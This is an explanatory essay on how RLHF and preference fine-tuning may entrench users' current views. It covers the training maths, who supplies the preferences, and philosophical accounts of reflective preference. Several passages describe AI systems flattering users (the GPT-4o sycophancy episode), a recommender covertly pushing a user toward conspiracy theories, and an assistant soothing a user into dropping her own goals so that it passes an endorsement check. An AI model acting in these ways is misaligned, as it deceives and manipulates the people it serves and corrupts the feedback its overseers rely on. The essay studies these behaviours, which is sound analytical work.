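# RLHF entrenchment: how optimising against current human preferences can lock in existing views

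## How RLHF works and what entrenchment means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. RLHF is the best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning, the general name for further training on such judgements. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The training uses the preferences people have when asked, including some they would give up after hearing an argument or gaining some experience. A system that serves people's current preferences well may also make those preferences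 harder to give up, an effect called entrenchment.

Suppose Joan has quarrelled with an old friend. She tells a chatbot that the friend behaved selfishly and that she means to end the friendship, and she asks for advice. Two answers appear side by side. One agrees that she has been patient long enough and offers to draft the message. The other asks whether something was going on in the friend's life and suggests waiting two weeks. Joan clicks on the first. Her click leaves a record of her message, both answers and her choice. If the developer trains on it, the record counts as evidence that an answer like the first is the better reply to a message like hers. The record does not show how long she had thought about the matter or which answer she would have picked a month later, though that might well have been the same one. Her click is an expressed preference. Her considered preference is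 what she would prefer after relevant information, argument and time to think, and the training data do not include it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest published descriptions of the procedure. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate handwritten examples of good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the resulting model was the starting point for the later stages. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four ranked answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

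Comparisons are not yet something a computer can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the two scores in this way, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out:

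$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing an answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of zero, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of one, people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of two, about 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every possible answer to Joan's message would not change these probabilities. The scores therefore rank answers against the alternatives that people happened to see. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the winning answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other.

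The reward model learns these scores. It is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the following loss small, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. After training on enough pairs, the model can do its intended job of scoring answers that no person has compared.

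In the last step the language model writes answers to prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

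where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and it is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat like those it learned from, and without a brake the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety.

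The value of $\beta$ matters more than its place at the end of the formula suggests. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Combine that with the Bradley–Terry formula and the odds between any two answers after training come out as

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

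with $p$ the share of people who prefer the first. Imagine that Joan's message has only two possible answers, an agreeing one and a questioning one, that the starting model gives each half of the time, and that six people in ten prefer the agreeing one. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 60 per cent of the time, which mirrors the people. With $\beta = 0.1$ it agrees about 98 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and real prompts have countless answers, but the arithmetic shows how a modest majority among the people who supply comparisons can become nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

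Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the same exact solution so that the language model's own probabilities replace the score. DPO then trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It optimises the same objective on the same kind of data, so worries about the preferences in that data apply equally to DPO.

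### Whose preference the model serves

Joan both asked for the advice and judged it, but in the InstructGPT work different people did these two things. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and the judgements came from contractors. Here, "raters" are people paid to compare answers for training, and "users" are people who talk to the finished system. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted, but acknowledged that raters could misread the writer's intention because they saw only the prompt and not the situation behind it. They also acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Most of the group were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.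 To limit costs, usually only one rater judged each comparison.

The raters shared some preferences. When the researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices were used in training. But the same company had recruited and screened all the raters for the same job, so the result does not show that users in general share these preferences.

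The division of roles affects whose views training entrenches. A rater who reads Joan's message has no friendship at stake and no decision to defend, and may well prefer the answer that suggests waiting. Training then rewards the answer that a stranger, following instructions, thinks Joan ought to hear. Lambert reports that practitioners have not settled whether the person who judges the answers should be someone other than the person who wrote the prompt, to avoid rewarding agreement. He traces the question to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers. Separating the two roles is hard in long conversations, because somebody has to choose an answer before the next message can follow.

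Chatbot products have since recombined the roles by showing users two answers and asking them to choose, or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Lambert notes that some developers train on these signals, while others use them only to compare models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that shape its models. In a longer account the following month, OpenAI explained that one update had added such ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The company concluded that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

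Company policies allow this. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version), the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. People who have opted out can still send feedback, which includes the entire conversation, according to an OpenAI help page. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, likewise stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. But "further training" can mean many things, and nobody outside the companies knows how much a click like Joan's influences a current model. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and even the balance between human and AI judgements is unknown for the latest systems. When an AI model judges by written guidelines, it mainly applies the preferences of whoever wrote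 them.

In pooled training, a single reward model learns from everyone's comparisons, while in personalised training the developer trains the reward model on one person's preferences. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list among the unexamined presumptions of RLHF the idea that one model can represent many people's preferences by adding them up. They warn that averaging a divided group can flatten the views of minorities within it. Anthropic's practice of removing user identities from feedback before using it fits the pooled approach, because feedback that is no longer linked to a user can't train a model for that user in particular.

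A reward model trained on pooled preferences can still lead a language model to give different users different opinions. The reward model scores an answer given a prompt, and the prompt often contains the user's view. If raters tend to choose answers that side with the user, across thousands of unrelated disputes, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. The language model will then side with each user, even when two users disagree with each other. The effect on each user is much like that of a model trained on their preferences alone, though no such training took place. Pooled training can therefore entrench views either by giving everyone the majority's opinion or by repeating each user's own opinion back to them.

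Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe the fully personalised case through a thought experiment in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A developer trains a reward model on the initial preferences of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, and then trains the chatbot to maximise that reward over long simulated conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. Qiu, He and colleagues note in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that most language models today optimise for all users collectively, whereas recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or posts, tailor their output to each user. They doubt that tailoring would help, since it would only replace one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each person. A product can also personalise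 its responses without training, by storing notes about a user and adding them to later prompts. Improvements to this kind of memory were part of the ChatGPT update that OpenAI later regretted.

### Entrenchment as a comparison

Checking whether a person's view has changed since they began using a system is a poor test for entrenchment, because people often change their minds without any help from software and keep most of their views for ordinary reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that measuring harm against a person's initial state treats every significant change as damage, although many changes, such as learning the news, do people good. Using the same baseline to test for entrenchment would treat every absence of change as suspect.

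The comparison that matters is with what would have happened otherwise. In their 2024 paper Carroll and colleagues define influence this way. They take the course that a person's reward function (everything that determines how the person evaluates outcomes, beliefs and moods included) would have followed if the system had done nothing, and call it the natural reward evolution. A system influences the person if it makes the probabilities of the various courses different from those. Entrenchment is a narrower notion of the same kind. Take a view that a person holds now and some later date, and count as revising it either dropping it, qualifying it or coming to hold it with clearly less confidence. The system entrenches the view if

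$$P(\text{revision by that date} \mid \text{with the system}) \;<\; P(\text{revision by that date} \mid \text{without it})$$

and if something other than good evidence or argument accounts for the difference.

Suppose that of a hundred people in Joan's position, 40 would change their minds about ending the friendship within a year if they never consulted a chatbot, but only 25 would after consulting one. If five of the 15 people who make up the difference held firm because the chatbot had drawn their attention to something true and important about the friend, entrenchment accounts for the other ten. No particular person has to be stuck, and Joan herself may be among the 25 who change their minds. A view can also weaken and still count as entrenched, provided that it would have weakened further without the chatbot.

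"Without the system" can mean several things. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. For a chatbot, that could mean a blank screen. But Joan would then have asked her sister or searched the web, and quite possibly opened a competing chatbot with much the same training. Removing one product might therefore change nothing, even if chatbots as a class have a large effect. Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot also doesn't isolate the role of RLHF, because a chatbot might hold people to their views because of the internet text it learned from before RLHF. Isolating the effect of preference-based fine-tuning requires comparing a model that has undergone it with the same model trained differently. Claims about entrenchment often don't state which of these comparisons they rest on, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

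We can't observe how people's preferences would have developed under different conditions, so we have to estimate it. In an early attempt, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trained one network to estimate users' initial preferences and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommendation policy. The researchers could check the predictions because they had direct access to the alternative trajectories. That check is impossible with real people, and the closest substitute is an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a system or go without it.

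Applying the clause about good evidence and argument requires someone to judge what counts as a good reason, which the probabilities cannot determine. That judgement is related to the question of what makes one preference better than another. Flattery is clearly not a good reason to keep a view, and neither is the absence of an objection that the person would have met elsewhere. Users can also mistake an agreeing answer for a second opinion when it largely repeats what they typed, which gives them unwarranted confidence in their view.

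### Three places where a view can stick

People who worry about RLHF entrenchment sometimes mean different things by it, because a view can become fixed at more than one point in the process.

One is the training target. Joan's click enters a dataset used to train a reward model, which keeps scoring answers by the preferences people had in the week they made the comparisons. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies his textbook that preferences drift both during and after labelling. A fixed target can therefore misrepresent people without changing them. If Joan has since made up with her friend and finds the chatbot's advice absurd, the target is out of date but hasn't changed her views. Carroll and colleagues show that a system with such a target may nonetheless act to bring people's preferences back to it, which they call reward lock-in.

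Entrenchment can also occur in the person. Even if the data were fresh and the reward model recently fitted, Joan would be less likely to reconsider because of the conversations she has had. This can happen without RLHF, since a chatbot with no preference training or a loyal friend could have the same effect. Evidence about this stage has to come from observing people, not from inspecting training objectives.

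The last is the population that supplies later data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a repeated training cycle in which raters compare the newest model's answers, the comparisons train a new reward model, and the reward model is used to train the next language model. Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on answers from the model family being trained, and he mentions that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. Raters therefore spend their working days reading a model's prose, and both they and users may bring opinions that earlier models helped to form into the next round of judgements. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick list as an open question whether repeatedly labelling preference data shifts the labeller's own preferences. If labelling or ordinary use does shift people's preferences, a developer who collects new data to correct an old target will partly be measuring the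 old model's effects.

One stage of entrenchment can occur without the others, and each needs a different remedy. Collecting new preference comparisons corrects an outdated training target, but it doesn't help a person whose view has already hardened. If the population's views have shifted, it can make matters worse, because the new data will seem to confirm the old.

### Sycophancy, manipulation, diversity loss and lock-in

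Sycophancy is the concept closest to entrenchment and the one most often confused with it. Lambert defines it as over-agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the cost of truthfulness, and includes it among the biases that pass easily from preference data into a finished model. Sycophancy is a behaviour that can be found by reading transcripts, but transcripts can't establish entrenchment, because it is an effect on people. If a user sees through the flattery and seeks another opinion, the answer was sycophantic but entrenched nothing. A model can also entrench views without adjusting its answers to what the user believes. If it gives everyone the same confident majority opinion and leaves out the best objection, people who already hold that opinion become less likely to revise it.

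Manipulation has no settled definition. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing accounts by four elements: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it can be said to act with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Covertness is the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people being persuaded generally know that someone is trying to change their mind. Manipulation can change a person's views rather than entrench them. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender gains more reward over time by turning Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, into someone who craves them. Entrenchment requires neither a plan nor concealment. A chatbot that agrees with Joan because training rewarded agreement in individual answers may leave her less open to reconsidering her views, even if nothing in its workings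 resembles a strategy for doing so. Manipulation and entrenchment overlap when a system reliably and covertly keeps objections from a user because doing so earns reward.

Qiu and colleagues use loss of diversity across a group as an observable sign of lock-in. This is sensible because the alternatives are hard to measure, but the sign can mislead in both directions. If a thousand people each have a personal model that confirms them in a different opinion, they may all be entrenched while the range of opinion stays just as wide. The range can also narrow without the system holding anyone to their earlier views, because people are persuaded by a good argument or all follow a fashion to a new view.

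Lock-in is the extreme form of entrenchment. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a state in which a set of ideas has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear, and they formally define it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Their examples, the belief that the sun goes round the earth and the acceptance of slavery, are on the scale of a civilisation. Joan's opinion of her friend could be deeply entrenched without being anywhere near lock-in. Evidence that a chatbot makes individuals somewhat slower to reconsider their views is evidence of entrenchment, but a conclusion about lock-in also requires premises about how widely the effect spreads and whether anything counteracts it.

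### Testing the definition

*A sound argument for a view already held.* Joan describes the quarrel, and the chatbot points out that by her own account this is the third time the friend has broken a serious promise, and that each apology came just before a request for money. Joan had not connected these facts. The chatbot has made her much less likely to change her mind, but it did so by giving her a good reason, so the definition does not count this as entrenchment. If it did, it would also count the advice of every competent adviser. The case is harder when everything the chatbot mentions is true but the selection is slanted. Suppose Joan had also written that her friend's mother was dying, and the chatbot left this out of its answer. A fair check is whether she would have stayed as firm if she had heard the other side as well. If not, the omission is part of the reason she stayed firm,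 and to that extent her view is entrenched.

*Objections heard and the view kept.* This time the chatbot challenges Joan. It raises the dying mother, asks whether Joan has ever let the friend down, and suggests waiting. She thinks it over for a week and ends the friendship anyway. Because her view has not changed, a study that measured only opinions before and after would get the same result for her as for the flattered Joan. But the conversation gave her a real opportunity to revise her view that she might not otherwise have had, so this is not entrenchment. She has examined her preference and how she came by it, so this may be reflective endorsement, meaning that she approves of the preference on inspection. If the chatbot had raised only feeble versions of the objections, however, she might have felt that she had dealt with them and been less open to them when somebody put them properly.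 That would count as entrenchment, even though the conversation looked like a debate.

Entrenchment can also keep a person from adopting a worse view. Suppose a man trusts his doctor, but new acquaintances online are drawing him towards the belief that doctors poison their patients. Without a chatbot, he would probably believe this within a year. But he talks to one most evenings, it warmly affirms whatever he currently thinks about medicine, and he enjoys the affirmation enough to spend less time with the acquaintances. A year later, he still trusts his doctor. The system entrenched his view by the definition, because it made the view less likely to change through pleasant company rather than evidence or argument, though most people would be glad of the result. If the chatbot had rebutted the poisoning story with good evidence, this would not count as entrenchment, because the definition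 excludes sound argument.

The baseline, then, has no special authority. Carroll and colleagues concede this about the natural reward evolution, which is not guaranteed to be an improvement, because people left alone drift into error as well as out of it. If a system entrenches a view, it has changed the odds of that view being revised by something other than good reasons. Whether it has done harm depends on what the person would have come to think instead and whether that would have been better.

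## Which preferences people would endorse on reflection

Critics of RLHF complain that it entrenches people's preferences instead of improving them. That complaint depends on a standard for what counts as improvement, and philosophers had been proposing such standards for decades before language models existed. By most of these standards, the better preference is the one a person would hold after thinking the matter over properly. Philosophers disagree about what that requires, which matters for Joan because her wish to end the friendship could pass some of their tests and fail others.

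A critic could also reject all preference-based standards and hold that some things, perhaps friendship, are good for people whatever they want or would come to want. That gives a firmer standard, but someone has to decide which things count as good.

### What thinking it over could mean

In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a smoker's craving for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as the smoker's wish to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants not to act on his desire for a drug, but takes it anyway. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same craving and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

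If Joan wants to send an angry message but also wishes she didn't act on anger, a chatbot that drafts it for her serves a desire she would disown. She could report this conflict today if anyone asked, without learning any new facts, but a click between two answers doesn't record it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model of changing preferences can't directly represent it either, because the model's reward functions evaluate what the AI does and can't evaluate a change from one reward function to another.

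It is unclear why a desire should gain authority merely by being about another desire, since Joan could also have a third-order desire about her second-order one, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary, in a passage quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, and Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of commitment had been "terribly obscure". He eventually proposed that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that they have no inclination to change it. Peeters grants that Frankfurt's revisions stop the regress but doubts that they explain what makes someone a person. They have another drawback as a standard for chatbots, because a companion could flatter Joan until she had no inclination to reconsider, and she would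 then count as satisfied.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes reflective equilibrium, a method for arriving at principles of justice that other philosophers have since applied to moral and personal questions of all kinds. You begin with your considered judgements, leaving out any you made while upset or frightened or when you stood to gain. You then look for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, you give up whichever you trust less, and you go back and forth until the two fit. In the more demanding version, you also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. Joan would leave out her click because she made it on the evening of a quarrel. She might then find that she forgave her brother for the same thing she now holds against her friend, and she would have to give up one of those two judgements.

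Other philosophers emphasise information. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact, has no stake in the matter and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), applied a similar idea to one person's wants. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly calling the relevant facts to mind. This therapy involves no praise or scolding, so any change in the desire has to come from the facts. To apply Brandt's test, Joan must repeatedly picture the friend at her dying mother's bedside and see whether she still wants to send the message.

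Peter Railton's 1986 adjustment, which matters a good deal for advice, was to ask what a fully informed person would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would not be dehydrated and might want nothing to drink, so copying the informed Lonnie's wants would be useless. But the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, an informed Joan who knows exactly what the friend was going through doesn't need a rule about waiting two weeks, but she might well want the uninformed Joan to follow one.

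Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to everybody in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, while looking for a goal to give a future AI far more capable than its makers. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but ignores his volition, meaning what he would have chosen had he known where the diamond was. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The first condition resembles Brandt's test, and the third brings in something like Frankfurt's second-order desires. Yudkowsky later restated the conditions in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* and added perfect self-knowledge. He recommends the target only to developers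 who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on something so complicated.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky named three things that make a wish count for less. Spread is unpredictability about where reflection would lead. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He also wanted strength to count as well as numbers, so that a strong and settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60 per cent. Under RLHF with a small KL penalty, by contrast, the preference of the same 60 per cent can determine nearly all of the model's behaviour. Yudkowsky said the essay was unfinished, and while still writing it he moved some of these rules from the core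 of the design to optional extras.

### Preferences that people fit to their circumstances

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing the change or learning anything about them. Elster distinguished this from learning and from the deliberate self-discipline of a Stoic who trains himself to want less. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options return, but someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has learned something, and will probably go on preferring it whatever becomes available.

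Suppose a woman works in an office where no woman has ever been promoted. She says she has no interest in managing people, and when a chatbot offers her two drafts of her annual review, she picks the modest one because she sincerely prefers it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who trace preferences about work, care, obedience and self-advocacy to unequal power, and who therefore refuse to take such preferences at face value. A reward model can't distinguish her choice from the same choice by a colleague who could have had the promotion and didn't want it.

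Adaptation is also a problem for the accounts of reflection. If the woman's second-order desires have adapted along with her first-order ones, she is glad to be unambitious and passes Frankfurt's test. Brandt's test does better, provided the relevant facts include what it would be like to run the department, but she can't imagine that vividly. Nor is every adaptation a defect. Many people who lose the use of their legs take up pursuits they had never considered and come to value them deeply, and it would be insulting to tell them that they only think so because they can't walk. Elster's reversal test also gives an awkward result for these people, since some of them would go back to running if they could and would still be right about the worth of what they had found.

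### The argument against training on expressed preferences

With these standards in hand, the complaint about RLHF becomes an argument that a reader can check step by step.

1. When a person's considered and expressed preferences differ, the considered preference has more authority over how an assistant should treat that person.
2. The two often differ.
3. Preference-based fine-tuning trains the model towards expressed preferences.
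4. So, wherever the two differ, it trains the model towards the wrong target.

Psychology gives the second premise considerable but uneven support. Kanwal and Tran summarise decades of research. People plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. They favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the equivalent death rate. They rank options differently when asked to choose between them than when asked to price them. These findings show that expressed preferences are unstable, but the instability has two possible explanations. The question may distort a settled preference, or people may have no settled preference, in which case there is no considered preference for training to miss. Earlier work by the same researchers supports the premise more directly. As in the example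 of Fred and the boxes, students held preferences about their education that rested on mistaken beliefs, in this case folk theories of learning, and the preferences changed when the researchers corrected the theories. It is unclear how often this happens across the things people ask chatbots. For a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, a week's reflection would rarely change which answer the user prefers.

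The third premise is nearly right, but a paid rater with no stake in the quarrel may judge closer to what Joan would prefer on reflection than Joan herself does that night. The training target differs most from people's considered preferences when it comes from users' quick clicks on their own conversations.

Even if all the premises hold, it follows only that RLHF optimises for the wrong target, and a target can misrepresent people without changing them. To show that RLHF entrenches existing views, a critic must also show that serving people's expressed preferences makes it harder for them to reach the ones they would endorse on reflection.

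The first premise also doesn't permit anyone to act on a guess about what Joan would think. Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of extrapolating people's preferences, warned against friends doing it to each other. He argued that people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there. He made an exception for a genie that can grant any wish, because he saw little moral difference between shooting someone dead and granting them a wish that will kill them. A chatbot giving advice about a friendship seems much closer to the friend than to the genie. It can tell Joan what she has missed, and if she rejects those considerations, it should still help her write her message.

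### More information than one mind can hold

The first premise has drawn the most criticism. David Sobel (1994) argued against the idea that a fully informed self could compare every life a person might lead. Knowing what a life is like requires experiencing it, and some lives depend on not knowing others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who has never known the alternatives. An informed self who has sampled thousands of modern lives can't experience that life as the Amish person does, because not knowing the alternatives is part of it. Trying the lives one at a time doesn't help, since each would affect how the next was experienced. Sobel also considered wiping the informed self's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but it is hard to see why a person in that condition would be a good judge of those lives.

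Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that giving a person all that information would also change their character and concerns. The original person could reasonably ask why they should care what the informed one prefers. Railton's version weakens the objection because his informed self only advises, and we do listen to people unlike us when they know more. But we listen because we think they have our interests at heart, and that is no longer obvious after so thorough a change.

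The best reply is to require much less knowledge. Joan needs to know only that the friend's mother is dying, which she knows but has stopped thinking about, and perhaps what the friend would say if asked. In Yudkowsky's terms this is a short-distance extrapolation, a wish she would readily agree with once somebody explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would make no sense to her at all. If the first premise is limited to short distances, it avoids almost all of Sobel's and Rosati's objections, but it also applies to far fewer cases. The examples that make entrenchment most worrying, such as a society that accepts slavery, are at medium distance at best. Somebody also still has to choose which few facts count as relevant, and a biased choice could produce whatever preference the chooser liked.

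### The same arguments in the opposite order

Samir has no opinion on whether the law should let people sell a kidney. He is about to hear two arguments. The first is that an adult's body is her own, and a ban prevents a sale that both parties want, leaving one poor and the other ill. The second is that people sell kidneys out of desperation, and agreeing out of desperation is not free consent.

If Samir reads the liberty argument first, he accepts the principle that an adult's agreement settles what may happen to her body. He then finds the desperation argument condescending, since poor people also take dangerous jobs for the money and nobody voids their contracts. If he reads the desperation argument first, he accepts the principle that agreement under severe need doesn't count. He then rejects the first step of the liberty argument, because it assumes consent that he now doubts.

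As a rough illustration, suppose his position runs from −10 (keep the ban) to +10 (allow sales) and starts at 0. Each argument moves him 6 points towards its side if he is neutral or already leans that way, and 2 points if he leans against it.

| | Liberty argument first | Desperation argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first argument | +6 | −6 |
| After the second argument | +4 | −4 |
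| After rereading both | +8 | −8 |

Suppose a person would end up on opposite sides of a question depending on which of two texts he read first. More reflection of the same kind would drive the two outcomes further apart, and the order in which he reread the texts would make no difference. Whichever view he reached, he would endorse it, and he could defend it and answer the other side. He could arrive at either of two reflective equilibria, a possibility that Rawls left open.

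A defender of considered preferences can say that Samir reflected badly, and should have given each argument the weight it would have had if he had read it first. On these numbers, that brings him back to zero. But a person who has accepted a principle has a reason to weigh the next argument in its light, and someone who never did so would never learn anything from arguments. A more promising defence is to count as considered only the views that a person would reach in every reasonable order. Yudkowsky does something similar when he has his AI leave options open wherever extrapolated wishes show too much spread. This saves the first premise, but only by making it cover fewer cases. Samir would have no considered preference about kidney sales for training on his stated views to miss.

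How common such cases are is an empirical question. Kanwal and Tran note that survey researchers have long known that the order of questions affects the answers, although an answer that changes with question order is hardly a reflective view. The finding is still relevant to chatbots, because a chatbot that sets out the arguments on a disputed question has to put one of them first. If it usually starts with the argument for the user's side, it could present both sides fairly and completely and still leave most users' views unchanged.

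### Endorsement that the system produced

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that request and order fast food. It is already unclear whether the assistant should obey the earlier or the later Alice. In the example, the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to her diet. So it soothes her. She comes to eat badly routinely and without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. When asked at the end, she endorses what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the first request would have found the outcome horrifying and the assistant manipulative.

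The assistant led Alice to give up her original view rather than entrenching it. Either effect can leave a person approving of the view she ends up with. Reflective endorsement was supposed to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, but if a system can produce the endorsement, the endorsement is no longer independent evidence that the system served her well.

Discarding the final Alice's verdict and going by the initial one would mean that she could never learn anything. Even if she discovered that her worries about food were groundless, the assistant would still refuse her a hamburger. Another option is to appeal to a third Alice, who is fully informed and has not been soothed. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal of this type, in which developers pick one reward function as the correct one and evaluate everything by it. They see nothing wrong with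 that if the developers pick well, but picking well is the hard part. The actual Alice can also still drift away from the ideal one. If the ideal Alice wants Alice to eat decent meals, the easiest way for an assistant to achieve that may be to order them without comment, so that the actual Alice never has to care about her health again.

### Judging a whole course of interaction from its end

Kanwal and Tran make a serious attempt to write reflective endorsement into the mathematics. They want developers to treat alignment as a problem of governing how an AI influences people's preferences over time. The preferences in their model come in layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. A trajectory $\tau$ is a record of everything that matters from the first step to the last step $T$, including the state of the world, the person's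 preferences and beliefs, the AI's actions and the way it presents things. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as well as it can estimate it, but only within several constraints. The one for reflective endorsement is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back with those preferences. It is high if she wishes a readily available alternative had happened instead. The constant $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate. The idea has merit because people often resent a piano teacher at the time and thank her later, and a measure of momentary satisfaction would rate that teacher poorly.

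But the system may have changed the preferences used to judge it. Suppose dissatisfaction is scored from 0 to 10, with a tolerance of 2. The soothed Alice is content when she looks back and scores 1, so the soothing assistant passes. If an honest assistant had kept reminding her of her goal, she would still care about her health. Having lapsed several times, she would wish the assistant had been firmer and score 4, so the honest assistant would fail. The constraint would rule out the better assistant because it left Alice's standards intact. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time, but this would help only if the period began before Alice was soothed.

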